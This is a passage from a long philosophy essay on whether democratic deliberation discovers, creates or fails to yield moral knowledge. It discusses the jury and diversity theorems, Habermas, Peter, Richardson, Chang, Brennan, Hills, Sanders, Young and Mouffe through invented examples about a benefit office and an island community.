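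No one has made a mistake, yet the total benefit is 60 units and the total harm is 200, so the rule is wrong by a standard that adds up gains and losses. Now suppose that the deliveries are quieter and harm each neighbour by only 1 unit. The total harm falls to 40 and the rule becomes acceptable by the same standard, but the vote is still 60 to 40. The vote cannot show which case the town is in because a ballot records only whether a person gains or loses, not by how much.

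Adding up gains and losses may not be the right standard. If the 40 stood to lose income from overcharging their tenants, many people would say that those losses should count for little or nothing, and the rule might be right even if total losses far exceeded total gains. The vote would again be 60 to 40. Voters who know their own interests perfectly each correctly answer a different question ("is this good for me?"), and their answers don't show how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

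Cohen can reply that a vote should express a belief about the common good. If the residents asked which rule was best for the town, and each had better than even odds of getting it right, the theorem could apply again. Nino would add that a meeting beforehand lets the 40 describe their nights. The other 60 might then learn that the harm is 5 units, not 1, which is knowledge of other people's interests. They might still vote for the bread. And if self-interest biases their view of the common good, they will err in the same direction, like the voters who all heard the false report.

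### Different ways of searching for the best solution

Landemore relies mainly on a newer result from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each solver starts at some possible solution, looks for a better one by her own method and stops when she can't find any. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops only when no member can improve on the current solution.

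Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and three solvers, here called Ada, Ben and Cal. Ada can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Ben can only improve *b* to *c*, and Cal can only improve *a* to *b*. Averaged over the four starting points, Ada scores 3/4 and the other two score 11/16 each. But Ada and Ben together always reach *d*, because Ben gets Ada past *b*, whereas two copies of Ada would still get stuck there. Romaniega says that no group without Ada could outperform her in this example, but on the theorem's own measure Ben and Cal together do, with an average of 13/16.

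Hong and Page assume that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that at least one solver can improve any solution short of the best, and that there is a single best solver. They then compare a randomly drawn group with a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a separate, larger draw. With probability one, there are group sizes at which the random group does better. As the larger draw grows, its top performers become copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. A large enough random group includes someone who can improve the solution wherever the others get stuck.

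In their computer simulation, the solvers searched 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths of up to 12 points and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and groups of ten random ones averaged 94.53. The gap was larger when steps could be up to 20 points long (93.52 against 96.08) and shrank to less than a point when groups had twenty members and steps of up to 12. However, the random solvers were individually only slightly less able than the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

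### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions are equally good, solvers may move between them without anyone being able to improve on either, so the group gets stuck. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes the problem. But Thompson thought the repaired theorem was trivial, because it compares a group that by assumption always succeeds with an individual who by assumption sometimes fails.

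The group of best solvers is really one solver copied many times. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group containing all six. Ten thousand rolls will produce far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver, and in the model they do no better than one. As she puts it, ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, but ten human painters would divide up the work. An employer choosing among real applicants, who cannot be cloned, therefore learns nothing from the theorem.

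Thompson also reran the simulation and reproduced Hong and Page's result. She then tested groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's diversity measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. If diversity had caused the random groups' success, more of it should have helped. She instead attributes their success to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

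Daniel Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), maintains that her objections are mistaken or beside the point and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds her discussion of randomness valuable. He proposes a tie-breaking rule to deal with the counterexample, since shoppers manage to choose between an apple and an orange of equal value. Romaniega answers that such a rule would only choose between two inferior solutions, while the problem is that nobody can find the better one. Page replied that his condition had always required someone who could find an improvement. That makes the theorem valid, but it also makes the group's success unsurprising, because the condition supplies a more capable person at every point where the others fail.

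Hong and Page had said that the identical copies are an artefact of their simplified version, and that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar. Romaniega disputes this too. He also proves a theorem with the opposite lesson. If a highly diverse group includes one member who makes things worse in one situation, its members can undo each other's work and settle on an inferior solution, while a less diverse group without such a member always finds the best one. He claims no social significance for his theorem, but it describes one way Landemore's uninformed participant could do more than cause delay.

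In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and judged them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. People who think differently may well help each other get unstuck. But Hong and Page's theorem doesn't establish that this happens often enough in politics to outweigh differences in competence, so Landemore's argument needs evidence of this from real groups.

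### One ranking of solutions

Even if the theorem had no flaws, it would have little bearing on values, because Hong and Page give every solver the same value function. Their example is petrol engine design, where everyone ranks the designs by efficiency. Ada, Ben and Cal search differently, but all agree that *d* is better than *c*.

In the invented benefit office, one neighbour puts *v*, the value of finding one more fraud, at 10 and the other puts it at 4, so they rank the thresholds in opposite orders. If they take turns as the solvers do, one will choose the strict threshold, the other will change it back to the lenient one, and they will never stop. Using different methods helped Ada and Ben, but the neighbours disagree about where the search should end.

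Diverse methods can still make such a disagreement matter less. Suppose a third citizen knows that seasonal workers' payslips arrive late, and correcting for this yields a program that flags 120 fraudulent claimants and only 150 innocent ones. It catches 40 more frauds than the lenient threshold and flags 30 more innocent people. Both neighbours consider this a better policy, though they still disagree as much as before about how much catching a fraud is worth.

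Romaniega doubts that an entire society can share one ranking. He cites the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that people with different evaluative standards need not converge on the same proposal, even after applying the same tests of what is right. A defender can reply that one of the rankings is still true and that discussion moves people towards it. That may be so, but this is Nino's argument about impartiality, and the theorem does not support it because Hong and Page take the ranking as given.

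### Anderson's objections

Anderson objects that both theorems omit much of what makes a democracy good at learning. The jury theorem leaves out differences in what voters know from their circumstances, as well as any connection between voting and the discussion before it. Hong and Page include diversity, but their solvers never vote, since they search until nobody can suggest a change. Neither theorem covers what happens after a decision.

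Both models therefore leave little room for dissent. In Hong and Page's model, a large enough random group agrees unanimously on the best solution. Romaniega points out that this fits badly with Landemore's own remark that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, which is why she needs majority rule. The jury theorem allows for a minority but gives its members a strong reason to abandon their view. If 101 independent voters, each right with probability 0.6, split 60 to 41 between two options that seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 to the power of 19, or roughly 2,200 to 1. A dissenter who accepted the theorem's conditions would have to conclude that she was almost certainly wrong. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* notes that Estlund also faults defences of democracy based on the jury theorem for demanding too much deference.

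A defender can say that the Condorcet jury theorem describes only the vote and leaves out the discussion before it. Discussion can make each voter more competent by spreading what particular people know. It need not destroy independence, because the theorem assumes that voters' errors are uncorrelated, and people who have talked to one another can still make up their own minds. Whether the gain in competence exceeds the harm from shared mistakes depends on how people deliberate. A defender can also treat each election as a new vote on the same question, with better evidence than the last.

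These additions answer Anderson fairly well where citizens agree on what would count as success. They help less with disputes about values, because another election among people with the same bias mostly repeats the error, and people who rank outcomes differently will interpret the new evidence differently. Estlund's answer to the problem of deference holds up better. On his view, the losers must obey the decision if the procedure was acceptable and better than chance, but they don't have to believe the decision was correct and can go on arguing that it wasn't. Peter thinks legitimacy should not depend on an independent moral truth at all.

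## The view that deliberation settles values rather than discovering them

Some philosophers think that certain questions of value have no right answer until people settle them. They compare to the question of which side of the road to drive on. Neither side is correct before a country chooses one, but afterwards anyone who drives on the other side is in the wrong. A country could choose its side by tossing a coin, but these philosophers think that people have to settle questions of value in a particular way, usually through fair discussion.

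Philosophers who hold this view disagree about how much is unsettled before deliberation begins. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) applied the view to moral norms in general, and Fabienne Peter applied it to political decisions. Henry Richardson limits it to gaps in duties that already bind people. Ruth Chang, who writes mainly about individual choices, limits it to cases in which neither option is better.

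### Habermas: what everyone affected could accept

Habermas thought that modern societies had lost the shared religious beliefs that once supported their moral rules, although their members still argue about moral questions as if reasons could settle them. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) proposed to rebuild morality on the one thing people still share, the practice of arguing. His discourse principle, (D), counts a norm as valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it in a discussion of reasons. A second principle, (U), applies this to morality by requiring that everyone be able to accept, jointly and without coercion, how general adherence to the norm would foreseeably affect each person's interests and values.

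The invented town voted for the rule on night deliveries, but the rule fails (U) if the residents beside the loading bays could not accept it, however many people gained. It would also fail if those residents consented only in exchange for free bread from the shopkeepers. Habermas wanted people to agree because the reasons convinced them, and he contrasted this with a contract that each side signs for its own advantage. He accepted fair bargaining in politics where interests cannot be reconciled, but a bargain doesn't show that a norm is morally right.

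Immanuel Kant had asked each person to test a rule alone, by considering whether she could will everyone to follow it. Habermas objected that people in a diverse society understand their lives too differently for anyone to do this reliably in her own head. They have to ask one another, under four conditions:

- The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
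- The participants mean what they say.
- No outside or inner pressure sways them, so only the better reasons decide whether they say yes or no.

He argued that anyone who tries to convince others with reasons already relies on these conditions. A chairman who locks out objectors and then announces that his meeting was convinced undermines his own announcement. Habermas hoped to derive (U) from these presuppositions and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, none of his critics and at most one of his followers thinks the derivation works, and he gradually came to present (U) as a hypothesis that best explains how people argue about morality. He also held that the rules of argument bind people only while they are arguing. A chairman who runs a fair meeting and treats people badly afterwards has broken no rule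 of argument, so Habermas's account of morality depends on whether (U) is correct.

### Rightness and truth

Habermas once defined factual truth as what people would agree on under ideal conditions. He gave this up, roughly because even unlimited discussion can end in agreement on something false, as when every astronomer agrees that a star has no planets and it has one. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article explains that he kept the definition for moral rightness. Agreement on a factual belief is at most a sign that the belief is true, whereas agreement on a norm shows that the norm deserves recognition, and for Habermas this is part of what makes it valid. Strydom (2018), in *On Habermas's differentiation of rightness from truth*, calls rightness "justification-immanent", meaning that nothing beyond the best possible justification makes a norm right.

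Nino's standard of validity was almost the same, but he used discussion mainly to correct the mistakes people make when they think alone. Habermas, who thought moral insight combines discovery with construction, gave discussion a larger role. The residents beside the loading bays can teach the others what broken sleep is like, and someone may discover that her argument was bad. When they all agree on a rule for good reasons, they also become its authors.

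Habermas can therefore fairly use the word "knowledge". A person can believe with good reason that a norm is valid and still be wrong, because an objection that nobody has thought of might defeat it. But someone who knows that a norm is valid knows that it would survive everyone's objections. She has not found a moral fact that would exist even if nobody could ever discuss it.

His claim also applies only to moral questions, about what is equally good for everyone. He separated these from what he called ethical questions, about how a person or community should live. Answers to ethical questions depend on particular histories and traditions, so he did not expect everyone to agree on them. In the invented benefit office, (U) might rule out a threshold that ruins innocent people to recover trivial sums. Several thresholds could remain, and the choice among them might depend on what sort of community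 the citizens want to be. Critics such as Seyla Benhabib and Hilary Putnam doubt that he can separate the two kinds of question, since (U) itself refers to people's values.

Christopher McMahon, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, asks what joint acceptance means in (U). It might mean only that people separately reach the same judgment, that the norm serves everyone's interests. Discussion would then inform their judgments but would not make any norm right. Or it might mean that no norm is valid until everyone has accepted it together. In that case nobody has a reason to judge the norm before hearing all the others, and anyone who departs from it makes it invalid, so nobody could criticise them for breaking it.

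A defender of Habermas can answer that a "no" counts only if good reasons support it. This keeps the rule-breaker from cancelling the norm at will. It also requires the others to assess her reasons, which they can do only if they already have some idea of what makes an objection good.

### Peter: knowledge without a standard outside the process

Peter wanted to keep the idea that democracy produces knowledge without assuming there is a correct answer for it to reach. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* she starts from the fact that people have different values for good reasons. She borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea that people are agents who form their own goals, as well as patients whose lives go well or badly. A ministry that worked out the best policy for people without asking them might improve their welfare, but would not respect them as agents.

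She also takes from Sen the claim that discussion shapes what people want and what they regard as a need. This gives her a reply to Estlund, who argued that a coin toss is as fair as an election. A coin toss can settle which of two thresholds a fraud detector uses, but it can't lead anyone to ask why the office needs a detector or to suggest a third threshold.

Her account of knowledge comes from the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who thinks that researchers produce knowledge by exposing their claims to criticism from many points of view. Longino sets four conditions for doing this well, none of which requires a correct result. There must be recognised places for criticism. Both the critics and the people they criticise must respond to what they hear. They need public standards to argue from, which they can revise. Wealth or position should not give anyone's opinions extra weight.

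Longino is especially concerned with assumptions that nobody states because everybody shares them. Peter contrasts her with Philip Kitcher, who would let the public decide what scientists should investigate but would not apply democratic values to the investigation itself. In the benefit office, a public vote on the threshold would not change the analysts' work. If the analysts had treated irregular wages as suspicious without asking why, people with seasonal jobs would have high scores wherever the threshold was set. Longino's conditions would let those people question how the analysts built the score.

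Peter uses this account to explain how dissent can last without anyone being mistaken. Suppose the majority and the minority have both answered every criticism and still disagree about *v*, the value of finding one more fraud. On her view, both sides may have reasonable values, and no standard outside their discussion makes either side wrong. She prefers this to Dewey's account because she thinks he has to assume shared goals for judging whether a policy has solved people's problem.

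But it is not obvious why a discussion that meets Longino's conditions should count as producing knowledge. Scientists who criticise one another also make observations, which can show that all of them are wrong. Two neighbours arguing about *v* may meet the conditions and still finish more confused than they began. They will know more about each other's reasons, which is worth something, but if no view of *v* can be mistaken, it is hard to see what they have learned about *v*.

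Peter (2012), in *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation*, gives a more modest answer. She grants that deliberation can be valuable for making people's beliefs more accurate. She adds that people who disagree owe each other a response, and that a discussion in which they give one has some worth as inquiry whatever its outcome. This is plausible, since someone who ignores a serious objection is a poor inquirer even if they happen to be right. But even if the neighbours inquired well in this sense, it doesn't follow that they know the answer.

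In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), Peter moves further from her original position. She considers an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change, and argues that legitimacy depends both on a fair process and on how decision-makers respond to evidence of what there is most reason to do.

### Richardson: duties that people make more precise

Richardson accepts that people have many duties whether or not they have discussed them. He argues in *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018) that some of these duties are incomplete, and that the moral community, which for him includes all persons, has the authority to complete them.

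A problem he had worked on earlier, in medical research, shows what he means. A team studying malaria takes blood from villagers and finds that one of them has an unrelated disease. The researchers plainly owe her something, since she let them examine her body and they now know that she is ill. They can't say nothing, but the general duty to help her may not determine whether they owe her a diagnosis, a referral, a course of treatment or treatment for life.

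On Richardson's account, the people involved first work out together what the duty requires. If others in similar positions reach similar arrangements, and the wider community accepts the result on reflection, a more precise duty comes to bind everyone. A later team that offers only a referral might then wrong its patient, even though the first team would not have. The new duty must be a way of carrying out the old one, so the community could not decide that researchers may keep quiet.

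On this view, deliberation creates a researcher's duty. Nobody was ignorant of that duty beforehand, because it did not yet exist. Afterward, she can know what she owes in much the same way as she can know what she has promised.

An open duty is hard to tell from one that people have not yet understood, because in both cases people disagree at first and later converge. The difference is whether they could have converged on something else without being wrong. Suppose the community had settled on referral. If that would have been equally acceptable, the duty was open. If it would have let patients down, the duty to treat them already existed and people discovered it. People cannot tell which is the case from a record of the discussion, so they have to judge by moral argument about referral and treatment. The community of all persons also never meets, so it is hard to say when it has accepted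 a norm and when a custom has merely spread.

### Chang: options on a par

Chang explains how a choice can be open even after the chooser has thought about it carefully. Suppose a graduate is offered jobs as a teacher and as a forest ranger, each paying £32,000 a year. She has spent a summer doing each kind of work. Neither job seems better to her overall, so she might conclude that they are equally good.

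Now the school raises its offer to £32,300. The new teaching job is better than the old one, since it is the same job with more money. If the old one had been exactly as good as the ranger's job, the extra £300 would make the new one better than the ranger's job. Yet she still doesn't think that teaching is better. Since the better-paid teaching job is not better than the ranger's job, the original two jobs were never equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

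The argument shows only that the jobs are not equal, and there are several possible explanations. She may not know enough about them, in which case she should find out more before choosing. John Broome thinks such cases arise because "better than" is vague. Joseph Raz concluded that the options cannot be compared. Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal.

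To show that the two jobs are comparable, Chang would have the graduate imagine a dreadful teaching job, at £12,000 a year in a school that is falling down. The ranger's job is clearly better, so those two are comparable. The graduate then imagines the teaching job improving a little at a time, in one respect after another, until it matches the real offer. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so the ranger's job and the real teaching job must be comparable too.

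This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, though removing enough grains does. Chang argues that her case is different, but Broome's explanation remains a serious alternative. Which of them is right matters less here than whether the graduate has failed to notice that one job is better. If she has, there is something for her to discover, but if the jobs are on a par, further research will not show that either is better.

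In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and related papers, Chang calls the reasons that come with the jobs, such as the pay and the fresh air, given reasons. When these leave the options on a par, Chang says, the graduate can instead commit herself to teaching. The graduate puts her will behind some feature of it, perhaps the chance to help a child learn to read. This gives her a new reason, so she now has more reason to teach than to be a ranger.

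Committing to teaching is different from picking it at random, because the commitment gives her a reason to stay even if the forest service then offers her £300 more. If she had picked at random, she would have no particular reason to stay after that offer.

Critics ask whether commitment alone can create a reason. If it could, a man who wanted to desert his family could make deserting them reasonable by committing himself to it. Chang avoids this result by holding that commitment creates reasons only where the given reasons don't settle the choice, and in his case they do. But the graduate could apparently still cancel her reason tomorrow by withdrawing her commitment, which is puzzling because a reason normally limits what someone can sensibly decide.

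The graduate now knows what she has committed herself to, which is knowledge about herself. She has not learned that teaching was better, because it wasn't, and a wise friend could not have told her the answer in advance. Whether many people with different stakes in a decision could make such a commitment together is a separate question.

### A fair discussion that endorses something cruel

Suppose an island community requires every unmarried mother to give up her child and live apart from everyone else. The islanders debate the rule openly each year. The mothers attend and speak for as long as anyone else, but they vote for the rule because their parents taught them that they deserve the punishment. If deliberation settles what is right, the islanders seem to have made this cruel rule right.

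Richardson and Chang can say that they have not. For Richardson, the islanders already had a duty to the mothers not to treat them like this, and a community can fill in the details of such a duty but cannot abolish it. For Chang, separating a mother from her child is not on a par with leaving them together, so no commitment could justify it. Both avoid the problem because they hold that part of morality does not depend on what people settle, and a sceptic will ask them where that part comes from.

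Peter's 2008 position is more vulnerable. If the islanders had thoroughly examined their shared beliefs about shame and kept the rule, she would have no standard by which to call the result a mistake. She could say that a legitimate decision need not be just, or ask whether the islanders had ever examined those beliefs and whether the mothers really had equal authority. Her 2023 position supplies a standard, since there was strong reason not to punish the mothers.

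Habermas can reply that the discussion was not fair enough. He required freedom from inner and outside pressure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom from self-deception among his conditions. A mother who votes for her own banishment because she has learned to despise herself is not responding only to the better reasons. The child is also affected, and nobody asked what it could accept. Habermas would say that these people would refuse the rule under ideal conditions, so it was never valid.

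This may be true, but the critic has to show it without assuming the answer. If the only sign of inner pressure is that the mothers accept something cruel, the critic has judged the rule first and used that judgment to fault the discussion. Independent evidence would help. For example, mothers who had lived elsewhere for a few years might come back and say they had been ashamed for no good reason. The islanders could reply that the mainland had corrupted these mothers, and it would take further argument to decide whether the island or the mainland had distorted their judgment.

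A critic may also ask why ideal participants would refuse the rule. If they would refuse it because it is wrong, it was wrong before they discussed it. A defender of Habermas can answer that they would refuse it because of what it does to mothers and children, and that "wrong" just means what people reject on such grounds when everyone's interests count equally. This answer is coherent, but it relies on equal concern for everyone's interests, which the islanders may not share.

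The larger difficulty is that no one can prove that a real meeting was free of hidden pressure or that everyone who mattered was heard. Agreement at a meeting therefore creates only a presumption that a norm is valid, which evidence of exclusion or manipulation can defeat. A norm is valid because people would accept it under ideal conditions, and agreement at a real meeting is evidence that they would. That evidence may be poor, as it is on the island, where everybody grew up with the same teaching.

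For any real group, this brings Habermas close to the view that deliberation tracks values. The group can get the answer wrong, because the standard is independent of the meeting it actually held, though not of discussion altogether. Habermas still insisted that people must really talk to one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he had to let participants speak for absent people, including those not yet born, by imagining what they would say. If two people may speak for everyone else, it is less clear why one careful person could not do so alone.

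A lone objector on the island can therefore be right even if every neighbour disagrees with her. She claims that they would accept her reasons if they could consider them without shame or fear. She may be mistaken about that, but the vote does not prove her wrong. If she can show how her neighbours were taught to feel that shame, she weakens the case for treating the vote as evidence at all.

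## The views that deliberation gives no knowledge, or that dissent has another purpose

Dewey, Cohen and Habermas would want the island's lone objector to speak, partly because her neighbours might learn something from her. Other writers doubt that the neighbours would learn anything, or think such learning matters less than these philosophers suppose. These doubts lead to very different ways of treating the objector, though people often combine them into a single case against deliberation. Jason Brennan would ask how well informed she is before giving her an equal vote, while Nadia Urbinati would protect her vote and her right to object regardless of what she knows.

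### Citizens with little time or incentive to judge well

In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public* that democratic theory expects citizens to hold opinions on far more subjects than anyone, himself included, could study. He thought people act on simplified pictures of a world they mostly never see, and that better schools would not fix this because nobody has enough time. Lippmann wanted trained administrators to govern, with the public occasionally stepping in to back one set of leaders against another.

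*When the people speak* (2020) divides the elitist case against citizens into three claims. The first is that citizens neither understand complex problems nor take an interest in them. The second is that even if they did understand, they couldn't express their views rationally. The third is that even if they could do both, they would still follow their leaders or peers instead of the arguments. Any one of these claims, if true, would count heavily against public discussion, so its defenders have to answer all three.

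In *Against Democracy* (2016), the political philosopher Jason Brennan explains why citizens so rarely make the effort to study the issues or question a comfortable prejudice. Someone who buys a bad car has to live with the mistake, but one ballot among millions hardly ever changes the result, so a voter has little reason to choose carefully. Surveys fit this explanation, as Herzog notes that many citizens cannot state basic facts about their own political system.

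Brennan combines this with a claim about rights. A defendant can complain if jurors ignore the evidence and convict her, even if she is guilty. Like jurors, voters make decisions that the state enforces on other people, so he thinks those people have a similar right to competent decisions. If giving more power to the well informed would produce better decisions, he thinks no right to an equal vote should prevent it. He calls such arrangements epistocracy.

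The argument depends on having a way to identify the people who would decide better. A test of political knowledge measures knowledge of facts. It would also tend to favour people with more money and schooling, who may know little about being a suspect in a benefit fraud case. Brennan's reply to this second problem is what he calls enlightened preference voting. Everyone votes, takes a short test and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had passed.

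Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on the benefit office's threshold, with these invented results:

| | Voters | Passed the test | Passed and chose strict | Failed and chose strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 800 | 400 | 220 | 260 |
| Irregular wages | 200 | 40 | 4 | 80 |

If every vote counts equally, the strict threshold wins with 564 votes. If only those who passed may vote, it wins by 224 to 216. But under enlightened preference voting, the lenient threshold wins. Among people with steady wages who passed, 55 per cent chose strict, so the statisticians assign it 440 of the 800 votes belonging to everyone with steady wages. Among people with irregular wages who passed, only 10 per cent chose strict, so it gets 20 of that group's 200 votes. This gives the strict threshold 460 of the 1,000 votes.

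That is a serious answer to the charge that epistocracy would ignore the poor. But the method infers the votes of 160 people from those of 40 others, who may differ from them in more than knowledge. For example, the office may have investigated a smaller share of the 40. Two people with full marks may also disagree about *v*, the value of finding one more fraud, because the test covers only facts.

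Dewey answered Lippmann with the shoemaker example, arguing that experts lose touch with needs they never hear about. Without an articulate public, he wrote, "the wise cease to be wise". Festenstein classes this as a charge of pragmatic self-contradiction, because an administrator who means to serve the public shuts out the people she must hear from to do so. Dewey credited even the rudimentary democracy of his day with forcing rulers to consult and persuade.

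Brennan can accept much of this, since he would restrict voting but not speech. Badly informed people could still march, complain and answer surveys, and officials could treat what they said as evidence about their lives. His disagreement with Dewey is then about whether officials would keep listening to people who can't vote them out. The forestry groups with so few women members give some reason to doubt that officials would.

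### A verdict without the reasons for it

Even if an electorate voted wisely, most citizens might have little moral insight. The philosopher Alison Hills makes a similar point about individuals in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong.

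Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong, to reach the conclusion from the reasons for it, and to do the same in similar cases. For example, Eleanor might not know what to think about leather shoes. Hills holds that a good person responds to the reasons that make an action right, so even a true belief taken on trust is not enough.

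Some philosophers go further and doubt that testimony can give moral knowledge at all. One difficulty, which Sarah McGrath has discussed, is how to recognise a moral expert. Anyone can check a weather forecaster against the next day's weather, but Eleanor can check her friend's moral record only with her own moral judgment.

A citizen learns even less from a vote than Eleanor learned from her friend. Suppose 60 people out of 100 vote for the lenient threshold, half because they think fraud does little damage and half because they think the state should not investigate poor people at all. Someone who adopts the majority's verdict can't also adopt the majority's reasons, because its members don't agree on any.

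Hills's case against deferring assumes that understanding matters enough to outweigh a better chance of being right. This is plausible when someone has plenty of time to think and her mistakes would harm nobody else. David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that it is much less plausible when other people bear the risk. Suppose a fraud investigator knows that she is too quick to suspect people and that a colleague judges such cases better. If she relies on her own judgment anyway, she puts claimants at greater risk of wrongful treatment for the sake of her own moral understanding, and they could fairly object.

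None of this counts against deliberation itself, since citizens who spend an evening exchanging reasons with former suspects may well gain the understanding Hills values, though people who only read the result do not. On her view, mistaken dissenters also have something to contribute. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody contests it, because the people who hold it forget the reasons for it. A dissenter may also accept the jury theorem's odds of 2,200 to 1 against her and still be unable to see why she is wrong.

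### Who gets a hearing

People can pass on their reasons only if others listen. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that in many discussions some people are not heard. Deliberation calls for speaking calmly and reasonably about a shared problem, and people with education and status have had more practice at this. Listeners also take some speakers less seriously because of who they are. Sanders drew on studies of American juries, which found that women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less and seldom became foreman.

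Sanders's claim about listeners implies that the trouble is more than a lack of practice, which training and fairer rules would fix. Prejudice rarely appears in a discussion as a bad argument that somebody could refute. A juror who stops paying attention when a cleaner speaks hasn't said anything to answer, so the cleaner may fail to persuade the juror however good her case is.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young shared much of this criticism. Scudder (2015) summarises their common claim: rules that permit only rational argument favour those in power and exclude people who express themselves in other ways. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also questions the demand that citizens put aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. A chairwoman who tells a seasonal worker to speak for the whole town rather than for seasonal workers discourages the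 worker from saying what nobody else in the room knows.

Young wanted to supplement argument with greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Greeting means acknowledging, before the argument starts, that the other people are worth addressing. A story can convey what a month under investigation was like, why it felt like an insult and how the whole benefit system looks to someone who depends on it. Stories can also mislead, since one vivid account of a fraudster with a sports car might make listeners forget that 9,800 of the office's 10,000 claimants are honest.

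Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies, takes these concerns seriously and reports that he and Rose Marie Nierras found many activists from the Global South who felt them acutely. But he points out that powerful people often refuse to give reasons, as when an autocrat says "because I said so", and that ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not give them.

Levine and Sanders can both be right, because they have different demands in mind. A claimant gains if the benefit office has to give reasons for its threshold, but she may lose if the office hears only objections made as reasoned arguments. An office could therefore accept objections in any form and still have to answer them with reasons.

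Sanders and Young criticise the way people deliberate, and their criticism presupposes that there is something to find out. The discussion could not have hidden the seasonal workers' interests unless those workers had interests that the others had missed. Their position is therefore compatible with that of Dewey, who also thought that hierarchy distorts what people know.

Young thought some people have good reason not to take part in deliberation. Her *Activist challenges to deliberative democracy* (2001) presents a dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The activist distrusts meetings whose agenda already excludes the alternatives she cares about, as a hearing on which of two thresholds to use would exclude abolishing the fraud detector. She would rather protest outside or refuse to take part, and the organisers can learn something from her refusal. According to Drake's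 *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation* (2007), Young concluded that democracy needs both deliberation and activism, although they usually can't happen together.

In *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, Talisse (2005) defends deliberation and challenges the activist in return. An obvious challenge is how the activist knows her cause is just if she won't discuss it with people who disagree. She can reply that she has discussed it at length with people the organisers never invited. That may justify boycotting one rigged meeting, but it wouldn't justify avoiding her opponents altogether.

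### Conflict that reasons cannot end

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that even a perfectly inclusive meeting would not find the right answer. She uses "the political" for a dimension of conflict that exists in every society, and "politics" for the institutions that impose some order on it. In her view, some choices are between ways of seeing the world that no neutral standard can rank. One citizen may see welfare benefits as a right and find it degrading to treat claimants with suspicion, while another sees benefits as a bargain that cheats have broken. Whichever view the benefits office adopts, she thinks it does so because that view's supporters had the power to impose it.

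If the office then announces that a reasonable discussion has produced a consensus, it makes the losers look unreasonable. Kate Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, quotes Mouffe's claim that every consensus is the temporary result of a "provisional hegemony" (the dominance of one group's outlook) and always excludes someone. Mouffe fears that people with no legitimate way to oppose a settlement will turn to more dangerous ones. She wants institutions in which opponents treat each other as adversaries who may fight to win, rather than as enemies to destroy. This view is called agonism, from the Greek word for a contest.

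Her argument depends on the claim that reasons cannot settle these conflicts, and their persistence is not enough to prove it. Two neighbours might disagree about *v* for decades because one of them is wrong, or because the thresholds are on a par. Mouffe also has to say who counts as an adversary, and she limits the term to people who share a commitment to liberty and equality but interpret it differently. If she can give good reasons for that limit, then reasons can settle at least one question of value. If she can't, the limit is one more exercise of power, and she has no grounds for telling the islanders that they are mistaken about the mothers they banish.

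Dewey differs from her less than the contrast between inquiry and conflict suggests. He took conflicting interests for granted, supported the Pullman railway strike of 1894 and thought discussion alone was too weak to reorganise society. The political theorist Marc Stears reconciles this with Dewey's talk of inquiry by treating cooperative discussion as a long-term goal and coercive action as a tactic for reaching it. Festenstein is wary of this division. He reads Dewey as offering tools for finding out where an unequal society goes wrong, and a way to keep its conflicts from becoming violent.

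Dewey and Mouffe still disagree, however. Dewey wanted citizens to judge conflicting claims in light of interests more inclusive than either side's. Mouffe would ask who decides which interests are more inclusive, since both sides in the benefit office will say theirs are.

One can also prefer open contest without believing that values are irreconcilable. The political scientist Ian Shapiro opposes political deliberation and distinguishes it from argument, in which people expect that one side will win, or at least that one side should. That expectation makes sense only if some positions are better than others.

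### Votes that do not depend on being right

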